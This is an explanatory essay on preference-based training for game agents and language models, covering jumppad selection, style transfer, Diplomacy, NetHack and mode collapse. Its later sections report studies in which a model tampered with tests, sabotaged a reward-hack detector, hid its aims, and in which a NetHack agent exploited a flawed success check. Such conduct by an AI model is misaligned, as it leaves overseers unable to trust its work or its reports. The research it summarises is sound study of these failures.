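The most direct test is in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight each other. Players start at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto different parts of the main map. The best jumppad can depend on where the other team is. The researchers wanted an agent that always took one particular jumppad.

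The agent saw only the screen, ten times a second, and controlled twelve buttons and two joysticks. An efficient player needs about ten seconds to reach a jumppad, and an agent that pressed buttons at random never reached one. Training had four stages.

| Stage | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9,875 hours of recorded human play | The agent reached a jumppad in 56% of runs, most often the middle one |
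| Fine-tuning | 300 successful human runs, 100 to each jumppad | It reached a jumppad in 89% of runs, spread more evenly |
| Reward model | 100 to about 500,000 comparisons of the agent's own runs | Over 90% accuracy on new pairs with only about 100 comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning | 9,600 runs, about a day of play | It took the chosen jumppad in nearly every run, though the right one needed an extra step |

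A program, rather than people, compared the runs. It ranked runs that ended at the chosen jumppad highest, then runs that ended at another, then runs that ended at none, and it broke ties in favour of the shorter run. Comparing every pair among 15 runs takes about 100 comparisons, which Jelley and colleagues estimate a person could label in under an hour.

So few comparisons were enough because the reward model was built on the fine-tuned agent's own network, which already distinguished the things that matter in the game. A second reward model instead received a randomly scrambled version of each image. Its accuracy for the right jumppad fell as the number of comparisons rose, reaching about 20%, far worse than guessing. Of the successful runs to the right, 84% had begun at the same starting point. Jelley and colleagues suspect that this reward model learned to favour short runs from that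 point, wherever they ended. The starting point was a spurious cue, and the reward model built on the agent's network did not rely on it.

In the last stage, the reward model gave each complete run a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then updated the policy as in COACH, except that they gave every action in a run the same credit, so they didn't have to work out which actions deserved it. They adjusted only the last layers of the network, which kept the agent close to its earlier behaviour.

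### Why the right jumppad was harder

With this procedure, the agent learned to take the left jumppad consistently. When the researchers made the right jumppad the target instead, the agent reached it in only about 40% of runs after a day of training, although the two tasks look equally difficult.

The difference came from how the agent behaved before reinforcement learning. At that stage, only 1% of its successful runs to the right jumppad started from the two right-hand starting points. If a third of all successful runs went right, that is about 3 runs in every 1,000. The algorithm updated the policy after every 16 runs, so such a run would have appeared about once in 20 updates, and there were only 600 updates in total. Even an accurate reward model could therefore rarely reward this behaviour.

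Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by adding a step before reinforcement learning. The reward model scored the runs it had been trained on, and the agent learned to imitate the top 20%. Runs to the right then became common enough to reinforce, and within the same day of play the agent learned to take the right jumppad almost every time.

Fine-tuning on the 300 selected runs had caused part of the problem, because it made the agent more reliable but also less varied. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning and applied the same reward models to the pre-trained agent, it learned left and right more equally, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate. This was also a mild form of the retraining test, since the reward models had been trained on runs from a different, though closely related, agent.

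The experiment shows that a modest amount of consistent feedback can select one of several behaviours in a complex game, but not that the agent can choose the right one for the situation. The program's preference never depended on the other team, and each run ended at the jumppad, before any fighting, so the results do not show which choice would have helped to win the match. An agent that always goes left loses the flexibility that made the three jumppads useful to human players.

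### Changing the style of an agent that already wins

A developer can also start with an agent that has learned to score highly and then change how it plays. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called ALIGN-GAP. The method is meant for commercial games, where an agent trained for points may look unnatural beside a cautious beginner or a player who collects every star. The paper tests it on smaller tasks: three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Hopper) and three Atari games (Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Alien).

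Liu and colleagues used only ten recorded episodes for each style, and nobody compared clips to train the agents. They call the recordings human data, but the robot recordings came from other agents trained on altered rewards. For example, agents for one style got no reward for moving forward, and agents for another got ten times the usual amount. For the Atari games, a program sorted an existing archive of play into three styles per game.

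The method has three parts:

1. A reward model compares stretches of the recordings with stretches of the agent's own play, and learns to score the recordings higher.
2. Calibration subtracts the score that the original agent would have received for its own choices in the same situations. Habits that the agent already shares with the recordings then earn nothing extra, and only changes of behaviour count.
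3. A curriculum moves the agent gradually from the game's reward to the calibrated one.

The combined reward is

R = (1 − α) × game's reward + α × calibrated reward

where α rises from 0 to 1 over a million steps of training.

The toy war game shows how this might work with two winning strategies. Suppose the agent rushes, which scores 10 in the game, and the recordings show building, which scores 9. The reward model gives building 2 and rushing −1, which calibration turns into 3 and 0. Building becomes the better choice once α passes 0.25. But an agent that changes its play in small steps has to pass through a blend of the two strategies, which scores 0 in the game and perhaps 1.5 after calibration. The blend scores higher than rushing only once α passes about 0.87. By then the game's own reward has too little weight to do much to correct mistakes in the reward model.

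The next table gives the usual game score in five of the 21 tests. A good result is close to the recordings' score, even if the original agent scored higher.

| Task and style | Original agent | Recordings | Reward model alone | ALIGN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, forward movement counts tenfold | 103 | 105 | 0 | 104 |
| Walker2D, effort costs nothing | 112 | 122 | 22 | 119 |
| Hopper, forward movement earns nothing | 88 | 31 | 1 | 37 |
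| Pac-Man, first style | 2,252 | 148 | 658 | 282 |
| Space Invaders, second style | 656 | 431 | 491 | 527 |

An agent that switched straight to the reward model often lost the ability to move, as the zero for HalfCheetah shows. The curriculum did the most to prevent this. Liu and colleagues ranked nine agents on each robot task by how close they came to the recordings under the altered reward. ALIGN-GAP came first in 10 of the 12 tasks. It came first or second in eight tasks without calibration, but never ranked above third when the curriculum was removed.

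Liu and colleagues acknowledge that similar scores can come from different styles, so they also looked at the play itself. In Space Invaders, one recorded style concentrated on the second and fourth columns and another on the left of the screen, so they compared which invaders remained at the end of a game.

In Pac-Man, matching the style of much weaker recorded play lowered the agent's score from 2,252 to 282. ALIGN-GAP treats the recordings as the target whether or not they show a strong strategy. Automatically preferring the expert's clips had similarly held back Ibarz and colleagues' agent in Breakout.

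### Diplomacy: a strong strategy among the wrong people

Other players make the choice of strategy harder, because whether a strategy works depends on what they expect. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but almost nobody makes much progress without help, such as another player's army supporting an attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

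Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why an agent that practises only against copies of itself does badly in Diplomacy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this practice can lead to a Nash equilibrium, which is safe against any opponent. In a game that requires cooperation, there may be endless workable conventions about whom to support and how to signal it, and people use only a few of them. Similarly, an agent that learned to talk only with its own copies would be very unlikely to invent English. Earlier work found that two equally well-trained agents could each look very weak when playing among copies of the other, because they had settled on incompatible equilibria.

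The agent DORA learned in this way, without data from human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but did poorly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

### Staying near human play

Bakhtin and colleagues keep the agent near human conventions with a penalty. They first train an imitation policy τ on recorded human games. A player with policy π then maximises

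expected score − λ × D_KL(π‖τ)

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities in π differ from those in τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average score that follows action a. Nash learning for language models has an equation of the same form.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, and that B is worth 0.05 more, where a player's score runs from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time, which is still close to human play. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time.

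A single value of λ therefore forces a choice between an agent that plays like a person and one that plays well. The agent Diplodocus avoids this choice by using several values. It predicts the other players' moves by modelling them with a range of λ values, which represent players from careful optimisers to people who mostly follow habit. It uses a low value for its own moves, so it searches for strong replies to roughly human play.

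The Diplomacy agent learned from human games rather than human feedback. Its reward was the game's score, and nobody judged its play during training. Diplomacy is still useful evidence because it shows what any agent trained on human feedback would face if it had to cooperate with strangers.

Four agents played 50 games each in a tournament with 62 people, whose skill ranged from beginner to expert. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An equal share of the score would be one seventh, or about 14%. The ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

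| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

A human player who averaged 25% over 13 games came second. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

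Starting from human play was not enough to keep an agent compatible with human players. In a separate test, agents played alongside others drawn from a fixed pool of mostly human-like programs. An agent that began by imitating people and then practised against itself, without a penalty for departing from human play, scored 15%. This was close to DORA's 13% and well below the two Diplodocus agents' 28% and 29%. The unpenalised agent predicted human moves less accurately as it trained, because a reward based on the final result did not encourage it to keep the conventions it had started with.

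### Three experts, one agent

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review seven games by each agent, without telling them which agent was which. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest. They disagreed much more about Diplodocus-Low, whose play one called exceptional, another very strong, and the third very weak. They reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

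One expert said that Diplodocus-Low sometimes made moves that no one would expect from a human but that were stronger than human play. Another thought that BRBot's results were better than its play looked. A reward model trained on these reviews would have received contradictory verdicts on the same agent, and some would have conflicted with the results. Game scores avoid this problem, but they don't measure which of two equally successful styles people would rather play with. All three experts again preferred to play with a Diplodocus agent.

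### A language model as the judge in NetHack

Expert reviews of long games are also expensive. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) replaced the human judge with a language model in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects equipment and fights monsters. The computer generates a new dungeon for each game, which ends if the player dies.

1. The researchers trained agents on the game's score and recorded games at regular intervals, so the recordings covered different levels of skill.
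2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of short messages that the game had displayed, such as "The door opens." It chose the more promising message or declined to choose.
3. A reward model learned from these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. New agents trained on the finished reward model, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

The researchers set the reward for the lower half of the messages to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the game, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first. Without this reduction, agents looped endlessly, chasing equipment they could not use. The endless rallies in Pong had a similar cause.

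Agents trained only on Llama 2's preferences got a higher game score than agents trained on the score, and combining the two rewards worked better still. On two tasks that required going down to the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained without Llama 2's preferences never succeeded, while the Motif agents made substantial progress. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the preferences helped because they rewarded events that usually lead to something good, such as opening a door. The people who judged Enduro had helped in the same way.

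Motif also passed a demanding form of the retraining test, in which new agents were trained in new dungeons with the reward model frozen. These agents sometimes did twice as well as those that had supplied the recordings, whereas new agents in the Atari retraining tests never did significantly better than the originals. One probable reason is that Motif's reward model takes only the game's messages as input, and many of the same messages appear in every dungeon. The reward model would not carry over to a game with different messages unless the language model judged those as well.

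### Choosing a style with a sentence

Because a language model makes the judgements, the style can be changed by adding one sentence to the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues added a different instruction to the prompt for each of three agents and compared them with an agent whose prompt had none.

| Instruction | Change in the relevant measure |
|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | 106% more gold |
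| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | 17% more descents |
| Prefer agents that engage in combat | 150% more kills |

The same recordings therefore yielded several reward models, each for a different way of playing, without any new judgements. The instructions sometimes had side effects. For example, the reward model for combat also favoured attacking the player's own pet, which the ordinary prompt had discouraged.

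Killing the pet raises an agent's score in NetHack. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99% of games, while those trained on Llama 2's ordinary preferences killed it in about 33%, though this second figure varied widely between runs. The preferences reflected something that people care about and the score omits.

### Hallucinating the goal

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The game gave 50 points for standing near her and nothing otherwise. With both the game's reward and Motif's, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

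But the agent almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mould, ate the corpse and stayed close to another monster without attacking it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game. Eventually the monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

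An agent trained on the task's reward alone never discovered this trick. The Motif agent had learned to survive and fight from Llama 2's preferences, and it used those skills to exploit a flaw in the task's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unacceptable behaviour together.

The researchers then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much. With the new wording, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. When an environment offers two routes to the same reward, a seemingly minor detail of the feedback can determine which one the agent takes. They also closed the loophole by counting success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still found the Oracle in some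 games, but less often.

### Human play and feedback compared

Jelley and colleagues come closest to measuring what pre-training adds. They trained another agent on the 300 selected runs without first training it on the 9,875 hours of general play. This agent failed to reach any jumppad in about 20% of runs, twice the rate of the pre-trained agent. Fewer than 10% of its runs ended at the left jumppad, compared with more than 30% for the pre-trained agent. When the pre-trained agent missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind, it often turned round and tried again, although none of the 300 runs showed this, whereas the other agent kept running into the wall.

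Training on general human play therefore gave the agent skill, the ability to recover from errors and a wider range of behaviours. Comparisons were then used to train it to choose among them. They were far easier to collect than the recordings, but they worked quickly only when the agent already showed the preferred behaviour often enough. Pre-training did not guarantee this. In the same experiment, the pre-trained agent learned to go left much better than the agent without pre-training but learned to go right less well, though these results varied considerably from run to run.

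Skill learned from a game's score can serve the same purpose as skill learned from people. Liu and colleagues compared ALIGN-GAP with agents that learned the game and the style together from the start. Even with the same total training, ALIGN-GAP came closer to the recordings' score in 10 of the 12 robot tasks.

Motif's agents had no human play to imitate, but feedback still led them to parts of the dungeon that the other agents never reached. The feedback drew on human knowledge because it came from Llama 2, whose training data included text about NetHack. When the researchers had a language model play the game directly, with little work on the prompt, it made no progress. A model that can recognise good play can therefore be a useful judge even if it plays badly, which is the assumption behind recursive reward modelling. But NetHack is widely discussed, and a language model would have much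 less to draw on when judging a new strategy game.

People judged more open-ended play in the MineRL BASALT contests, which set tasks in the building game Minecraft that can be done well in many ways. Jelley and colleagues name a review of the 2022 contest as one of the two works closest to their own, because it showed that human feedback could improve large imitation agents. These tasks are harder for a reward model than the three jumppads, because a program can check which jumppad an agent reached, but judges have to set aside their own preferred design to rate two very different buildings as equally good.

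## Language models: from judged conversations to tasks with many routes to success

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, usually including text about strategy games, before anyone trains it to play one. Motif used knowledge gained this way to judge play in NetHack. Feedback after pre-training mostly changes how likely each behaviour is, as it does for game agents that start by imitating people.

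In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the trajectory is the complete answer. Raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt. But a developer may later use the model as an agent that runs programs, reads the results and continues for hundreds of steps, with nobody judging the intermediate steps.

Faults that are rare in single answers can become likely over a long task. Suppose each step a model takes has an independent 1% chance of being unacceptable. A rater who sees one step will approve of it 99% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one unacceptable step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

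### New prompts: preference training and imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of adapting LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta that is small and old by today's standards:

- Imitation trains the model on example answers.
- Best-of-16 has the imitation model write 16 answers, from which a reward model picks one.
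- Preference training uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model.

In one task, the models summarised Reddit posts. The training data were about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, and the new test material was news articles. In the other task, the models followed written instructions. This task had two new test sets: AlpacaEval, a mixture of public instruction sets, and a harder set in which each prompt contained several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answer was better than a reference answer.

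| New test | Best to worst | Loss compared with familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, preference training, imitation | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | Preference training, best-of-16, imitation | Similar for all three |
| Linked steps | Preference training, best-of-16, imitation | Clearly smallest for preference training |

Preference training beat imitation on every new test, but it was already ahead on familiar prompts. Only the set with linked steps gave clear evidence that its advantage grows as prompts become less familiar. The reward model for summaries also worked well on new material, predicting 75.8% of human choices on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, where human raters also agree less with each other.

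The results depend heavily on GPT-4's judgement. As a check, Kirk and colleagues had people label answers to 25 inputs from each test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 picked the preference-trained model's summary over the reference 24% of the time and the imitation model's 8% of the time. The human labellers picked each model's summary over the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but I would put less weight on the news comparison given this disagreement.

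Some theory supports generalisation of this kind. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the generalisation error of a preference-trained policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and a condition on feature coverage. Such bounds normally concern new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so they don't cover a move from chat to a strategy game.

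### Fewer different answers

Summaries of the same post also varied much less in wording and meaning after preference training than after imitation. Kirk and colleagues measured this by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They also measured whether the summaries' statements contradicted or implied each other, and found no meaningful difference between the two training methods.

Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. Best-of-16 did not have this effect on wording or meaning, so using a reward model can't be the whole explanation. In the instruction task, early tests showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

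When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the imitation model, the answers became worse and even less varied, although the imitation model's own answers are more varied.

### How a slight preference becomes a fixed strategy

The penalty can leave a model with one strategy even when two are almost equally good. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by working out the policy that training would reach if it solved the problem perfectly. The best policy has the same form as the one for a Diplomacy agent that stays close to human play. For the rush and the build in the toy war game,

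P(rush) / P(build) = [P₀(rush) / P₀(build)] × exp((R(rush) − R(build)) / β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the rush scores 1, the build 0.9 and the losing blend 0, and that the starting model chooses them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Rush | Build | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 43% | 9% |
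| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | Almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |

Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main experiments. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the rush about 10⁴³ times as likely as the build.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters prefer the rush. If raters had no preference, 1,000 comparisons would still favour the rush by at least that much about 6% of the time. Sampling error alone can therefore lead training to produce a policy that almost never builds.

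A very strong penalty avoids this but also keeps more of the losing blend. A β of 0.1 is a reasonable compromise in this example. But if the rewards of two winning strategies differed by 0.5, the same β would make the one with the higher reward about 150 times as likely as the other.

Concentrating on one strategy can be fine. The formula applies separately to each prompt, so if the reward model takes the map into account, the agent can rush on one map and build on another. Concentration causes problems when the reward model doesn't distinguish between maps, when an opponent learns to expect the rush, or when further training needs examples of building to reinforce. The agent that rarely reached the right jumppad had the last of these problems.

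A strong penalty can also keep an agent on a familiar strategy when the reward model correctly prefers another. In the Diplomacy example, the agent mostly chose the order people usually give, even though the other order was worth more.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential term is 1 and the starting ratio stays the same whatever the penalty. In theory, a model that rushes nine times as often as it builds before training will still do so afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, this is a greater loss of variety than the formula predicts, so the training process probably adds to it.

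*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that extra loss to the goal of maximising average reward. When several solutions are similarly good, this goal itself drives a policy towards a few of them, and the penalty only counteracts that effect.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to claim the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse, but the two positions are compatible. The paper proves that if the starting model gives every action a probability above zero, the best policy does too. That probability can still be so small that the strategy is lost in practice, as with an agent that builds once in 10⁴³ games.

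None of this explains why a stronger penalty made the model's summaries less varied in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. The formula predicts that a stronger penalty would bring the model closer to the imitation model, whose summaries were more varied. But the formula describes a perfect solution, and real training may end far from it.

### Keeping more than one good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, which changes only the rewards:

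1. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in the current batch, take the one that the starting model finds most likely, and call it the anchor.
3. Raise or lower the reward of every other good answer so that the best policy will give it the same probability as the anchor.

In the earlier example, the starting model rushes 90% of the time, and the rewards are 1 for the rush and 0.9 for the build. With a threshold of 0.8 and β of 0.05, the rush is the anchor, and MARA raises the build's reward to 1 + 0.05 × ln 9 ≈ 1.11. This margin over the rush's reward exactly offsets the build's lower starting probability, so the best policy uses the two strategies equally often.

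In many runs of the number task, MARA trained the model to give 1 and 2 about equally often while still getting nearly full reward. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, to answer open-ended chat prompts. The comparison included two standard training algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and two versions of MARA that measure the distance from the starting model in opposite directions.

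| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual direction | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, opposite direction | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA produced better answers and at least as many distinct kinds of answer, but the margins of error on the last column are about 0.25, so only the bottom row shows a clear difference. Neither version's answers varied in meaning as much as the starting model's. In a drug discovery task, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than a standard method, but the molecules' broader structural variety was about the same.

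The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability under the policy. If the rush is worth 10 and the agent plays it 90% of the time, its scaled reward is about 11. If the build is worth 9 and the agent plays it 10% of the time, its scaled reward is 90, so training pushes the agent towards building. The scaled rewards are equal, at 19, when the agent rushes about 53% of the time and builds about 47%.

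Playing strategies in proportion to their reward works well when there are two and both win. It works less well when one is mediocre, because a strategy with a reward of 5 would still be played in about a fifth of games. MARA avoids this with its threshold, but it doesn't help a winning strategy that the reward model scores below that threshold. Neither method can correct a reward model trained without any example of a build succeeding.

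### Where recent models lose their variety

Models also lose variety at stages other than preference training, which accounts for little of the loss in some recent models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage of training in 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish the data and the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ.

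The Think models were first trained to imitate worked solutions from two larger models. The Instruct models started from the resulting Think model and were trained to imitate answers from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

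| Line | Change at imitation | Change at comparisons | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety of meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7% | 93% |

(The changes are percentages of the pre-trained model's variety, averaged over the tasks.)

Training on comparisons removed a lot of variety from the Instruct models but little from the Think models, which already had little. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data affects when variety is lost. They didn't vary the data alone, so this is more a comparison of training histories than a controlled experiment. It is also imperfect evidence about human feedback, because a GPT model judged some of the pairs used to train the Instruct models.

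A model also loses variety when it stops giving wrong answers, which is not a drawback. The researchers therefore measured variety among correct answers separately. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost variety in one set of programming tasks, but 83% in a test of following format instructions.

The trade-off was clearest in stories. A judging model chose the Think and Instruct models' stories over the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The Think models' stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, so counting different words would have hidden the loss. Similarly, counting different unit movements in a war game could hide that every game is a rush.

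Having the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning did not restore variety, and it made them less accurate, for example by 32 percentage points on geometry problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is in the models themselves and that changing the format at the time of use can't undo it. They measured only final answers, so a model might still reach the same answer by several routes, which is the kind of variety that matters in a game with several winning strategies.

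On a set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained model solved 56% on the first attempt and the Think model solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, every model solved between 94% and 97%. On these problems, training made the model more reliable without giving it much new ability. This fits the idea that feedback mostly selects among behaviours the model already has.

### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in agent tasks

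Feedback on conversations can also fail to reach the model's behaviour as an agent. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written documents or in the prompt.
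2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. One trick was to make the test program exit early with a signal that normally means success.
3. They gave it safety training based on preferences, using ordinary chat prompts.

The model learned to cheat in the second stage, as the researchers had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the programming tasks had never rewarded. In one test, the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims.

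After the safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. This is unsurprising in theory, because a policy that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in chat give the same answers to chat prompts, so feedback on those answers can't distinguish them. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

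Three remedies helped. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, and the second was to use more varied prompts in the safety training, which widens the coverage of the feedback. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. This reduced the later misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. A likely reason is that permitted cheating did not involve breaking rules, so the model did not learn to break rules in general.

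The study's tasks have more than one route to the reward, since a program can pass its tests by being correct or by tampering with them. But the misbehaviour came from a flawed automatic score, and the researchers had deliberately told the model about the flaws. The experiment therefore shows how far feedback on chat can repair a model that has learned to cheat, but not how often that feedback would fail in a model that had never done so.

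In several incidents in 2026, agents under test pursued their goals by unauthorised routes. The testing organisation METR investigated one of these incidents in a report that August. These incidents can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because developers train such models on many signals at once, including imitation, comparisons and automatic scores.

### Leaving Minecraft out of the feedback

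A cleaner test would exclude one environment from the feedback entirely. Alignment researchers have discussed an informal proposal online that uses Minecraft as this environment. The game has no fixed goal, so an agent can be very good at it and still make it miserable for everyone else. In one commonly told example, a player asks a language model for wood, and it chops down the player's tree house because the house is made of wood. In another, a player asks to be kept safe, and the model walls the player in.

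Both examples have several routes to the stated goal. Wood from the forest and wood from the tree house fill the same chest, and only an agent that takes the owner's wishes into account has a reason to choose the forest. The proposed experiment separates skill from respect for such wishes:

1. Train the model to play well, using only goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one place.
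2. Train it on human preferences in other settings, with no Minecraft examples.
3. Let it play with people, and see whether it respects what they care about.

Training would exclude feedback such as "this waterfall is pretty" or "the other players are having fun", because such feedback would directly teach the model what the experiment is meant to test. The Minecraft contests at the end of the previous section allowed it, so they tested something different.

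Nobody seems to have published a full run of this experiment. The results would be hard to interpret because a model's pre-training text almost certainly includes discussions of Minecraft and of what annoys other players. An agent that spares the tree house may have learned to do so from that text, not from preference training. A less familiar game would reduce this problem, and a series of increasingly unfamiliar games could show how unfamiliar a game must be before the agent stops behaving well.

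Failures could also be misleading. Some Minecraft agents collect wood with a single command that finds and removes the nearest suitable blocks, so the model may never get the information that those blocks belong to a house. Better values wouldn't fix that failure, because its cause would be what the agent can perceive. Players also accept pranks in a game that they would resent elsewhere, and a model that detects it is in a game might reasonably act on that. Good behaviour could mislead too, if the model behaves well only because it recognises the situation as a test. This spurious cue would be especially difficult to deal with, because making the scenario stranger may also make it look more like a test.
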